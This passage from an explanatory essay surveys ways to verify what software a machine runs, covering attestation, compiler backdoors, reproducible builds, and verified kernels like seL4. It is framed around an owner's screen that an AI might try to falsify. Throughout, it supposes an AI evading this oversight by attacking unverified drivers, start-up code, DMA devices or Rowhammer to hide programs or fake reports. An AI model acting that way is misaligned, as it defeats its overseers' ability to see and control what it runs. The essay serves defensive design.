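- anything changes the program's code, or anything other than the program changes its output;
- another device component accesses memory directly while the program runs;
- the verifier's challenge changes, which stops malware from using an old run to answer a new request.

The report covers the code, the output and the flag. If the flag is 1, the verifier can conclude that this code ran to completion after the request and produced this output. To demonstrate the idea, the researchers built a fire sensor whose temperature and humidity readings come with such a proof. Malware can still prevent the sensor from reporting, but it can't substitute a false reading without being detected.

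This is quite close to what Roger asked for. A routine that copies the kernel's list of processes to a screen could have the same kind of proof, but the proof would not show that the list was correct.

| Design | What a valid report shows | Lines of verified hardware code | Time to check the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRASED | The current contents of memory | 434 to 481 | Under half a second |
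| RATA with a clock | The contents, and when the program last changed | 601 | 0.6 seconds |
| RATA without a clock | The contents, and since which request the program has stayed the same | 656 | 0.8 seconds |
| APEX | The code ran to its end and produced the reported output | 1,385 | 184 seconds |

The line counts for RATA and APEX include VRASED. APEX takes far longer to check mainly because it adds five variables, such as the addresses where the program begins and ends, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Three minutes is still practical, but the jump from under half a second suggests that exhaustive checking quickly gets slower as a design grows.

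The ban on interrupts is a problem for devices that must react to events immediately. *ASAP* (2022) makes proofs of execution compatible with such events, and *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) continues this work.

### Recording the path a program takes

APEX does not protect a program from its own bugs. When a program calls a function, it usually stores the address at which to continue afterwards. If input that is too long, such as a name, overwrites this address, the processor continues somewhere else in the program. An attacker can sometimes use this to run fragments of the program's own code in an order that does something its author never intended. The hash is still correct, because every instruction that runs is in the measured file.

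Control-flow attestation records the jumps a program makes so that the verifier can check whether the program allows that path. According to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), early systems folded all the jumps into a single hash, much as a TPM folds measurements into a register. The verifier has to work out which path produced the hash. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible paths, and loops add many more. Most recent systems therefore send the full list of jumps.

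*Tiny-CFA* (2020) does this on top of APEX by automatically adding instructions to the program to log each jump. Some attacks change a program's data, such as a dose or a price, without changing its path. To detect these, *DIALED* (2021) also logs the program's inputs, so the verifier can replay the entire run and compare the results.

Recording the path with special hardware can require a lot of extra logic and memory. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues estimated that LiteHAX, which needed the least extra hardware of the three systems they compared, would roughly double the MSP430's logic and need 150 kilobytes of dedicated memory, more than twice what the chip can address. Long logs are another problem. In *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations*, Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2025) try to shorten them by predicting how the path can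 be represented more compactly.

A compromised device can also withhold the log. Newer auditing systems interrupt the program and send the log when, for example, the log's storage is full or a time limit has passed. The device's software cannot prevent this delivery. That would matter for the display guarantee because it allows the screen only a fixed delay. If no report reached the owner's phone in time, the phone could show a warning instead of an outdated program name.

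Caulfield and Rattanavipanon (2024) argue in *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* that such a log is useful as evidence only if the verifier can analyse it. Their tool, SABRE, uses the log to find the instruction that corrupted an address and generates a repair for two common kinds of memory error, all without the source code.

However good the analysis is, it can only detect departures from the program as written. If the AI wrote a program to copy private files, the analysis would not flag this, because copying them is part of the program.

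### Larger machines

The proofs for VRASED, RATA and APEX do not apply to an ordinary PC. They cover a single-core chip that runs simple software at fixed addresses, and they allow the hardware to stop everything else during a measurement. A PC runs many programs at once on several cores, moves them around in memory and handles interrupts constantly. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues expected that adapting VRASED even to other microcontrollers would require new assumptions about the hardware and changes to the proofs.

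Researchers are extending runtime checks to larger machines. *HPCCFA* (2026) obtains evidence about a program's path from hardware performance counters, which many processors already have for counting events such as branches. It therefore needs no special recorder, but two different paths can produce the same counts. A trusted checker, separate from the untrusted application, checks whether the evidence fits the expected behaviour, so it is part of the trusted computing base. The method only detects deviations, whereas protections such as Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology are designed to prevent certain attacks from succeeding.

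*HPCCFA* also describes earlier work that does not follow a program's path. One system inspects the memory of enclaves, regions that the processor shields from the rest of the machine. Another places a protected component beneath virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine, and tells remote users whether their virtual machine is still intact. The second arrangement has an advantage for the owner's screen because the checking component is outside the operating system that the AI might attack.

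AI models usually do most of their computing on graphics processors, which the designs for microcontrollers do not cover. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards control-flow attestation for programs that run partly on an ordinary processor and partly on a graphics processor. This could help detect tampering with the software that runs a model, but it would reveal much less about the model itself, because a neural network performs nearly the same sequence of operations whatever it is asked to do, and the differences are in the numbers.

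## Getting from source code to the machine code that runs

An attestation identifies the bytes a machine has loaded, but people review source code. Suppose the owner has read the kernel's source, including clip, and approves of it. Someone compiles the source and hashes the result, and the owner's phone uses that hash as its expected value. If the compiler translated clip wrongly, or added something not in the source, the expected value is the hash of a bad kernel, and the phone will accept that kernel. Compiling the source again with the same compiler won't reveal the fault, because it will produce the same bytes.

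### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in three stages how someone could use a compiler to do this deliberately and leave no trace in any source file.

1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, and the copy can include any amount of extra material.
2. A compiler written in its own language can pass on information that its source no longer contains. Thompson's example is the notation \v, which stands for a character called the vertical tab. The first time, a programmer has to write into the compiler's source that \v means character number 11. Once that version has been compiled, the programmer can replace the 11 with \v itself. Each new compiler then gets the number from the one that compiled it.
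3. A programmer can pass on a hidden attack in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that Thompson knew. A second alteration made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a compiler. After compiling this version once, the programmer can restore the original source.

From then on, compiling clean compiler source produces an altered compiler, which turns clean login source into an altered login program. A reviewer who reads every line of both sources will find nothing wrong. On the owner's machine, such a compiler could make the kernel omit one process from its list of running processes. Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not write entirely themselves, and added that the attack would also have worked through an assembler, a loader or processor microcode.

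### Independent builders

One precaution is to have many people compile the same source and compare hashes of the results. A build is usually called reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons, most often because the result contains the build time or the name of the build directory.

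Once developers have removed such differences, an attacker who controls a single builder's machine is easy to detect. The attack on the software company SolarWinds was of this kind. The intruders' program waited for the compiler to start and then rewrote a source file, so the product customers received did not match the company's source code. An independent builder compiling the company's source would have obtained different bytes.

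Reproducible builds remove the need to trust any one builder, but users must still trust the tools that the builders share. If all the builders use Thompson's compiler, they will all obtain the same altered bytes.

### A second compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for a shared compiler, based on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Let *S* be the compiler's source code and *A* the compiled version under suspicion. In the simplest case, *A* is supposed to be what *S* produces when it compiles itself. The tester also needs a second compiler, *T*, with a different origin. Then:

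1. Compile *S* with *T*, and call the result *B*.
2. Compile *S* with *B*, and call the result *C*.
3. Check whether *C* and *A* are identical, bit for bit.

*A* and *B* will contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if *A* has no hidden alteration, both do what *S* prescribes, so they must give the same output when they compile the same source. If *A* has a hidden alteration that it inserts into new compilers, *B* lacks it, and *C* will differ from *A*. To escape detection, an attacker would need to have altered *T* in a matching way. *T* can be slow and may even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect these compilations.

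Wheeler formally proved the method and used Intel's C compiler to test it on version 3.0.4 of GCC, the most common compiler on Linux. At first the bytes did not match, even though nobody had tampered with the compiler. GCC's build procedure had copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished compiler mixed two compilers' output. Finding this took a long time, but after Wheeler corrected the procedure, the bytes matched exactly. In a comment on the news site LWN, Foxboron (2024) described a later case outside academia where volunteers built the small Mes C compiler on three Linux distributions and got the same hash each time.

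A match shows that *A* corresponds to *S*, but *S* may be malicious. Wheeler warns of an attacker who adds a self-preserving alteration to the source of one version and deletes it from the next. Reviewers who skip that version will never see the alteration, so it is safest to repeat the test on every release before using it.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Building an operating system takes more than a compiler. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, carried out an attack like Thompson's with strip, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs. They altered one copy of strip in the seed, the set of ready-made programs with which a build begins, of the Linux distribution NixOS. The alteration survived every rebuild of strip from clean source. In the finished system, 3,790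 of the 3,791 programs a user can start from the command line carried a harmless marker. The exception was the browser Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip. The Python interpreter was among the altered programs, so an owner who had read total.py and checked its hash still would not have known what the machine was doing with it.

Everything built, and the system passed its functional tests. Malka and colleagues explain that neither of the earlier checks would detect the attack, because builders who start from the same seed all use the same strip, and diverse double-compiling replaces only the compiler. That is how diverse double-compiling is normally used, but Wheeler had already suggested treating all the software on a machine, including strip, as part of the "compiler" under test. The tester would then need the source code for all of that software and a separate, trusted machine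 to rebuild it on.

Another approach is to make the seed small enough to read. In 2023 Guix, another Linux distribution, announced a collection of more than 22,000 packages built from a 357-byte program. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes an equivalent text version of this program, with comments and one two-digit code per byte, that a person can check by hand. The program builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds the next, and the chain leads through simple assemblers and a minimal C compiler to GCC. Guix originally relied on about 250 megabytes of ready-made programs.

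The chain still depends partly on outside software. Guix runs the first builds with a prebuilt 25-megabyte program, about 70,000 times the size of the seed, on a prebuilt Linux kernel. The live-bootstrap project, which aims to build a complete operating system from minimal seeds, also needs outside tools to prepare the process. StageX, a distribution designed for verifiable infrastructure, starts from 181 bytes and has several parties sign the results.

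### Proving a compiler correct

A compiler with a clean history can still make mistakes. In 2011 researchers tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other widely used family of compilers. Lecture slides from the summer school OPLSS quote the researchers' finding that many of the bugs made compilers produce wrong code without any warning.

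Csmith found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Its main theorem is roughly:

if CompCert translates source *S* into assembly code *A*, every behaviour of *A* is a behaviour that *S* allows.

Assembly code is a readable form of machine instructions, and a program's behaviour here means what can be observed from outside, such as its output. The theorem refers to what *S* allows because C leaves some choices to the compiler. If a program adds the results of two functions, one of which prints "a" and the other "b", C permits either order, so the compiled program may print "ab" or "ba" but nothing else. Thompson's altered login program would violate the theorem because it accepts a second password that its source rejects.

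The theorem does not cover source code whose behaviour C leaves undefined, such as code that writes past the end of an array. An 80-letter name causes this error in the kernel with the 64-letter slot, so the theorem does not protect that kernel, and the owner also needs a proof about the source. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) adds that CompCert's theorem does not guarantee that a compilation will succeed within a reasonable time.

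CompCert's original development took about 35,000 lines in the proof language Coq. Only 13 per cent of these were the compiler itself, so each line of compiler needed nearly seven lines of specification and proof. Some parts still have no proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) examined the known bugs and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. This is good evidence that the proofs work and that bugs remain in the unverified parts.

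Engineers already use CompCert where errors could have serious consequences. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use for safety controllers in nuclear plants. The controllers' developers strictly avoid the compiler's unproved extensions.

Thompson's argument still partly applies to CompCert, because its developers convert it from Coq into OCaml and compile the result with the ordinary OCaml compiler. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists both steps in CompCert's trusted computing base. If someone had altered the OCaml compiler, CompCert's proof would still be valid, but the program on the owner's disk might not be the one the proof describes.

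CakeML, a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml, closes this gap. The compiler is written in the language it compiles, and its developers apply it to its own source inside a proof assistant, software for writing and checking proofs. Each step of the translation is a logical deduction, and the result is machine code together with a theorem that this code implements the compiler. The owner has to trust the proof checker, but no earlier compiler can pass on a hidden alteration through the translation, because none is used for it.

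CakeML's theorem originally relied on a mathematical description of the processor, which the real processor might not follow. In *Verified compilation on a verified processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) designed a simple processor, Silver, and proved that its circuit design matches the description. A single theorem then covers every step from a CakeML program to the behaviour of the circuit. They ran the processor on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and the approach extends to programs as complex as compilers and proof checkers. This system comes closer to Roger's request than anything available for an ordinary PC, but Silver is a proof of concept, and people would have to rewrite existing software in CakeML for the theorem to cover it.

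### Checking the result instead of the compiler

It is also possible to check the compiler's output without proving the compiler itself correct. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) did this for seL4, a small kernel whose C source had already been proved correct. They used a formal model of the ARM processor to turn the compiled kernel into a mathematical description of what its instructions do. They then used automatic provers called SMT solvers to match this description with the meaning of the C source.

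If GCC had mistranslated a function or inserted something, the match should have failed. The check therefore removes GCC from the trusted computing base, whatever its history, and could also accept output from a compiler that an AI had written. But someone has to repeat the check for every new version of the kernel, and the solvers might not find a match.

The check covered 9,500 lines of C, but not the kernel's hand-written assembly routines or the accesses that control hardware directly. It worked for all the functions in the earlier proof at GCC's first optimisation level. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, it also worked for many at the second level, which ordinary Linux software commonly uses. Others later built a similar tool for 64-bit RISC-V processors. The check relies on the SMT solvers being correct, and *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for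 Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work on repeating their reasoning in a more dependable tool.

### Linux packages and AI software in 2026

Most software has no proof of either kind, but reproducible builds have become common. Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, made them a requirement in May 2026. Under the rule, announced in *bits from the release team* (2026), new packages cannot enter the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and neither can updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Older packages that cannot be reproduced may stay for now, and developers can ask for exceptions. Levsen reported that 97.2 per cent of the next release was reproducible on ordinary PC processors, with 512 source packages still failing. The figure for the previous release was just over 95 per cent in 2025.

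The remaining few per cent of packages still matter to an owner, because one altered program with enough rights could falsify what the screen shows. Levsen's example is a computer with 2,268 installed packages, of which 60 are not reproducible. The figures also take Debian's own copy of each program's source as their starting point. Phoronix's *debaudit Announced As Debian Source Package Auditor* describes separate Debian tools for checking that this copy matches what the original developers published.

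Builds can also stop being repeatable as they age. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, summarises a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of Android apps. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. They could build 83 per cent, and 94 per cent of those builds were still identical. Most of the failures occurred because a required component was no longer available.

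AI software is much further behind. Much of it consists of Python packages from a public registry called PyPI. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, studied 12,180 popular releases with two automatic rebuilding tools. Only 15.4 per cent of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1 per cent of the other's were identical to the published packages. Many of the differences were harmless, and when a further tool allowed for these, 60.2 and 78.9 per cent of the rebuilds from equivalent source matched. But then comparing hashes is no longer enough, and the rules for what counts as harmless become part of the trusted computing base. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, notes that Python packaging has no defined way to make reproducible builds, though Cannon thinks one could be introduced without extra work for package publishers.

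The heaviest computations in an AI model also pass through compilers for graphics processors, such as XLA and Triton. Both rely on LLVM, which has no overall proof of correctness like CompCert's. Neither CompCert nor CakeML produces code for graphics processors. XLA and Triton also commonly compile code just in time, so independent builders often have no finished file to compare.

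## Operating systems and applications that have been proved correct

Even with a perfect compiler, the owner needs a proof about the kernel's source code. Researchers in Sydney completed one for the small kernel seL4 on 29 July 2009. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes seL4 as the first kernel with a machine-checked proof of its code.

### A kernel small enough to prove

On an ordinary computer, the kernel includes device drivers, file systems and network software. All this code has full control of the hardware, so a mistake anywhere in it can corrupt the list of processes. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need such control. Everything else runs as ordinary processes, which the microkernel separates from one another. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), a designer of the microkernel of that name, puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating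 system. Heiser adds that the work of verifying a kernel grows with the square of the specification's size. Twice as many functions would mean roughly four times the work.

seL4 controls access through capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each give their holder one specific right, such as writing to one page of memory. Programs can make six kinds of request to the kernel, and five of them require a capability. The sixth only gives up the program's turn on the processor. For most requests, the kernel first checks everything without changing anything, and then carries out the request in a phase that cannot fail. The proof therefore has few half-finished operations to deal with.

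The kernel doesn't manage free memory either. At start-up it gives all free memory to the first process, and after that, a program that needs the kernel to create something must supply the memory for it. An AI on such a machine could not deprive the screen of memory by making the kernel run out.

### From specification to machine code

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe four versions of the kernel:

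1. The abstract specification gives the effect of every request, but not how the kernel achieves it.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool generates it from a prototype in the language Haskell.
3. The C code is what programmers wrote by hand for speed.
4. The machine code is what the processor runs.

The proofs connect neighbouring versions by refinement, which means that the more detailed version never does anything the less detailed one rules out:

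behaviours of machine code ⊆ behaviours of C code ⊆ behaviours of executable specification ⊆ behaviours of abstract specification.

The check by Sewell and colleagues completes the chain by linking the C code to the machine code. Many kinds of property proved about the short abstract specification therefore also hold for the machine code.

These proofs imply that the seL4 kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop and never writes past the end of an array. Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants. One is that if a capability to reply to a program exists, that program must be waiting for a reply. Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144.

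### Keeping the AI out of the screen's memory

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification allows something it should not. Klein and colleagues therefore proved security properties of the specification itself.

These theorems start from a policy *p*, a diagram of which parts of the system have which rights over which others. The owner's policy might have two parts, AI and Screen. The AI may send messages to Screen but has no right to write to its memory. Let *s* be the state of the machine before a step of the kernel and *s*′ the state after it. Simplified, the theorems are:

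if the rights in *s* stay within *p*, so do the rights in *s*′ (authority confinement);

if the rights in *s* stay within *p*, the step changes only what *p* lets the current program change (integrity).

The other two theorems need a condition that the first shows still holds after each step, so they apply to any number of steps. No code the AI runs and no request it makes to the kernel can change Screen's private memory. This proves the "for every input sequence" part of the display guarantee for a kernel that people use.

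For this to work, the policy must not, for example, give the AI control over Screen or let the two exchange capabilities. An owner can check such conditions by reading the policy, without knowing how the kernel works.

A third theorem, on confidentiality, shows that the AI cannot tell apart two runs that differ only in data it has no right to read. The display guarantee doesn't cover secrets, but a machine that sends signed reports to the owner's phone must protect its signing key. This proof was harder, and the researchers had to change how seL4 shares out processor time because the kernel's choice of which program to run next could have leaked information. The theorem also requires device interrupts to be off, so drivers must repeatedly check whether their devices need attention. It provides little assurance against leaks through timing.

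### What the proofs cost

Klein and colleagues give the effort in person-years:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof that the C code meets the specification | 20.5 |
| Proof for a faster route for messages | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Check of the machine code | 2 |
| Language for describing a system's capabilities, with proof | 2 |

A figure of about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines often appears in discussions of AI and verification. It is in a 2026 funding call from the ARIA programme whose thesis Dalrymple wrote, and Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, repeats it. Neither gives a breakdown. The 9,300 lines are the 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code that Klein, Derrin and colleagues (2009) reported in the original paper. But Trustworthy Systems counts only 7,500 of these as verified, since the proof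 omits the assembly code and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. (Heiser gives 8,500 verified lines.)

The figure of 27 person-years is harder to trace. It may be the sum of the second to fifth rows of the table, which is exactly 27. If so, it covers several later proofs as well as the original one, and leaves out writing the kernel. Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 person-years for designing, documenting, implementing and verifying the original kernel.

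Either number is a poor guide to how much work a similar project would take now. About 9 of the 20.5 person-years for the main proof went into general tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years, including 6 for the proof. The total is twice what a standard formula predicts for writing a kernel of this size conventionally, without a proof.

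The original proof had about 200,000 lines, and the proofs have since grown to well over a million. Someone has to repair them whenever the kernel changes. Small optimisations that took about a day to write took two or three days to verify. The verified kernel was also a little slower. In 2014 it needed 227 processor cycles to pass a message from one program to another, while the best unverified version needed 188.

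### Processors, cores and timing

Each proof applies to a particular processor and configuration. The entries below combine the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with its later news.

| Processor | Code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved in 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
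| 64-bit x86, as in most PCs | Proved, except the faster message route | Not proved | Not proved |

Not every board or setting in a row has all the proofs. The last row is the most disappointing for the owner, because no theorem yet shows that the AI's programs cannot write to Screen's memory on an ordinary PC.

All the proofs cover only a single processor core. Heiser reports work on a version that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. seL4 also has a conventional multicore version, but that version has no complete proof, and developers have found bugs in it.

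The display guarantee allows the screen only a fixed delay, so timing matters too. Researchers calculated the longest time seL4 could take to handle any request, but only for an Arm processor that is now mostly obsolete. The calculation became outdated because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. The researchers have since repeated it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors. A newer version of seL4 can also guarantee each program a share of processor time. The code of this version has been proved correct on RISC-V, and engineers plan to extend the proof to 64-bit Arm.

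According to Klein and colleagues, the proofs assume that the processor works as documented. They also assume that the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code, and the handling of caches and of the processor's memory-address tables are correct. The security theorems further assume that no device writes to memory without going through the processor.

### Ironclad Apps

seL4 separates programs but doesn't show a distant user what they are doing. Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2014), in *Ironclad Apps*, came closer to Roger's request. Their system lets a user send data to a remote machine and know both which application is running there and that every instruction it executes obeys the application's specification.

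The verification covered the whole software stack, which consisted of a kernel, drivers, system libraries, cryptographic code and four applications. One is a notary that numbers documents so that nobody can later dispute their order. Another protects passwords by hashing them with a secret. The third is a counter that several users can trust, and the fourth is a database that answers statistical queries without exposing any individual's data.

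The programmers wrote specifications and code in Dafny, a language whose tools search for proofs automatically and need human hints only when they fail to find one. The tools then check the resulting assembly code against the specification, so the compiler is outside the trusted computing base. The project took about three person-years, far less than seL4. The two figures are not directly comparable, because automatic tools did much of the proving and the proofs relied on a large automatic solver as well as a small checker.

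To assure the user, the application creates a key pair, and the machine's security chip signs a report that links the application's measurement to its public key. A user who encrypts data with that key knows that only the measured application can read it. The proof also shows that the measured bytes meet a specification of their behaviour, which an ordinary attestation doesn't do.

This would be an excellent way for the owner to learn which program is running, but only on a machine that does a single job. Every instruction must obey the application's specification, so the machine cannot accept a new program every minute from an AI unless somebody also specifies what those programs may do. The guarantee also depends on the hardware and does not cover physical attacks on it. None of the four applications has a screen to protect, because users receive their answers over the network.

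### Attacks on DARPA's vehicles

Proofs about software are more convincing if skilled attackers have tried and failed to break the software. HACMS, a DARPA project cited by Dalrymple, ran from 2012 to 2017 and tested verified software on real vehicles. According to Ammann, the project produced flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, that withstood attacks by expert red teams, which are groups that attack a system on its owner's behalf.

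Boeing's Little Bird is a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers divided the software on one of its computers into compartments that ran on seL4. A red team had about six weeks to attack the system, starting with control of a compartment where ordinary Linux ran the camera. The team could crash that compartment but could not get out of it or disturb the flight.

This resembles the display problem, with the attackers in the AI's place. But Linux and the camera software remained unverified, and the trial tested only whether that software could damage anything else. An attacker who controls the camera's compartment can still send false pictures. So the result supports the claim that seL4 can contain hostile software. It gives much weaker support to Dalrymple's broader conclusion that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs, since six weeks of failed attacks cannot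 establish that.

Heiser describes a later public test at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, where DARPA invited visitors to take over a drone that ran seL4, and nobody succeeded. The attackers in both tests were human. ARIA's funding call reports that an Anthropic model has since found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most carefully secured operating systems, so an AI in the camera's compartment might attack more effectively than the red team did.

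### Verified isolation in the cloud

A hypervisor lets one physical machine run several virtual machines and keeps them apart. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a verified component of its hypervisor. Customers have been able to use it since June 2026 on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. InfoQ (2026) describes it as the first verified hypervisor isolation in a major public cloud.

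AWS did not verify the entire hypervisor. As Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, explains, the engine controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it and cannot reach customers' data directly. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what the team proved:

- Every verified operation does what its specification prescribes. It also finishes, and causes no memory or run-time errors.
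- If two runs differ only in one virtual machine's private data, an observer outside it cannot distinguish them, except through information that the machine may release.
- An operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other one unchanged.

The second and third properties closely resemble seL4's confidentiality and integrity. The team also proved that the locks used to coordinate simultaneous work are correct. seL4's single-core proofs do not cover such locks.

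When Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the project at a 2026 conference, the models and proofs had grown from 260,000 to about 330,000 lines. They covered the main operations for creating, running and stopping a virtual machine, but not yet managing attached devices or the full handling of interrupts. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, whereas anyone has been able to download seL4's code and proofs since 2014. The company Neutrality may follow with a second product, Atoll, a cloud platform it is building on seL4.

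An owner could run the AI in one virtual machine and the display program in another, where the AI could not tamper with it. The same isolation would also stop the display program from inspecting the AI's machine. The display program could show which software that machine started with, but for anything started later it would depend on reports from inside the machine, which the AI might falsify.

### Where verified systems still fail

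Klein and colleagues name three ways a security proof can fail: the logic may be wrong, the assumptions may be unrealistic, or the theorem may not mean what people thought it did. They consider faulty logic a non-issue in practice with a good proof checker, and the record so far mostly supports this view.

The best-known independent study is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017). They reviewed and tested three verified systems that spread their work over several computers, and found 16 bugs. Some made servers crash or return wrong results. Most of the bugs were in the thin layer where verified code meets the unverified operating system and network, and the others were in specifications and verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

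seL4's own history is similar. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. But developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified code that the verified configurations contain, including the start-up code, and in assumptions about the hardware and compiler. This is the project's account of its own work, though outsiders can read all the code and proofs.

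When the seL4 Foundation released version 17.0.0 in 2026, it thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues that the release fixed. The reported issues were in configurations without proofs and in code that the proofs for verified configurations do not cover. Some of the changes affect security, so the foundation advised users to upgrade.

Proofs therefore seem to work where they apply, and we should expect attackers to target code the proofs don't cover. An AI that wanted to falsify the owner's screen would have little reason to attack seL4's verified code if it could more easily attack the start-up code or a driver.

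### The display guarantee on a machine built on seL4

Andronick warns seL4 users in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that using a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified. Suppose the owner builds a machine on seL4, and the AI can run programs only by asking a launcher to start them. The launcher hashes each program, starts it and keeps a list. A display program draws the list, and a graphics driver passes the picture to the screen.

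| What must be true | Status |
|---|---|
| The AI's programs cannot change the memory of the launcher or the display program | Proved on Arm and RISC-V, for one core |
| The machine starts with the right capabilities in the right places | Proved for the set-up program on one 32-bit Arm board; the kernel's start-up code is an assumption |
| The launcher's list matches what is running | Not proved |
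| The display program draws the list correctly | Not proved |
| The graphics driver shows what the display program drew | Not proved |
| The screen updates within the fixed delay | Kernel timing analysed on some RISC-V processors, but not the other parts |
| No device changes memory directly | Assumed |

The launcher is necessary because seL4 has no list of programs. seL4 tracks memory and running sequences of instructions, but not which file the instructions came from. The launcher must therefore maintain the invariant suggested earlier, that each entry in the list holds the hash of the bytes loaded, and seL4's proofs do not cover this. The list stays correct only if the launcher is the only component that can load code. If it gave an AI's program the capabilities to arrange its own memory, that program could load instructions that nobody had hashed.

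Proving the launcher and the display program correct looks feasible. Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 from small separate parts, most of which have fewer than 500 lines of code. First attempts suggest that automatic tools can verify parts of this size one at a time, because seL4 prevents the parts from interfering with one another. However, Heiser's example of a LionsOS machine is a shop till whose business logic is written in Python. On such a machine, the launcher would have to identify the scripts as well as the interpreter.

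The graphics driver is a bigger obstacle. In Heiser's till, it is an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine. seL4 can stop this driver from damaging the rest of the system, but the driver still controls what appears on the screen. If the AI's programs draw on the same screen, they can send the driver input designed to exploit a flaw in it. Even without a flaw, they might draw a false list over the real one. Heiser advises against reusing Linux drivers for safety-critical devices.

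The owner could instead give the display program its own simple screen, which the AI's programs cannot use, and a new driver for it. The driver might be small. A second-year student wrote LionsOS's driver for an Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux equivalent. Or the owner could have the list sent to their phone, much as Ironclad Apps sends its results over the network. The phone's software would then be part of the trusted computing base.

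Neither option solves the problem of devices that write to memory directly. Graphics and network hardware commonly do this for speed, and a device that the AI had reprogrammed could overwrite the launcher's list without making any request to seL4. Many machines have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach, and LionsOS uses one to confine the drivers it borrows from Linux. But none of seL4's verified configurations takes the IOMMU into account.

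## The hardware that every proof assumes

seL4's proofs stop at the processor. They represent it by a mathematical function that takes the contents of the registers and memory and returns their contents after one more instruction:

next state = Step(current state).

The theorems hold for a real machine only if its chip computes Step and has no other effects that matter to the owner. Chips behave this way nearly all the time, or ordinary software wouldn't work. But an AI trying to falsify what the screen shows could look for the exceptions.

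### Where real chips depart from the model

A fast processor often reaches a decision in a program before it has the data to make it. It guesses the outcome and carries on, then discards the results if the guess was wrong. The model assumes that this discarded work has no effects, but in a real chip it can leave traces in the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, and other programs can detect those traces by timing their own memory accesses. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks that use such traces to let a program read data it has no right to read. These attacks only read data, so they cannot change the kernel's list of processes, but they could expose a signing key that the machine keeps in ordinary memory.

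An effect known as Rowhammer threatens the screen more directly. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in cells arranged in rows, and heavy use of one row can flip bits in the rows next to it. Kim and colleagues described the effect in 2014 and caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. seL4's integrity theorem assumes that memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it, and Rowhammer breaks that assumption. A program that uses only its own memory, as the theorem requires, might still change an entry in the launcher's list. In 2015, researchers at Google showed that an ordinary program could use Rowhammer to take full control of a Linux machine.

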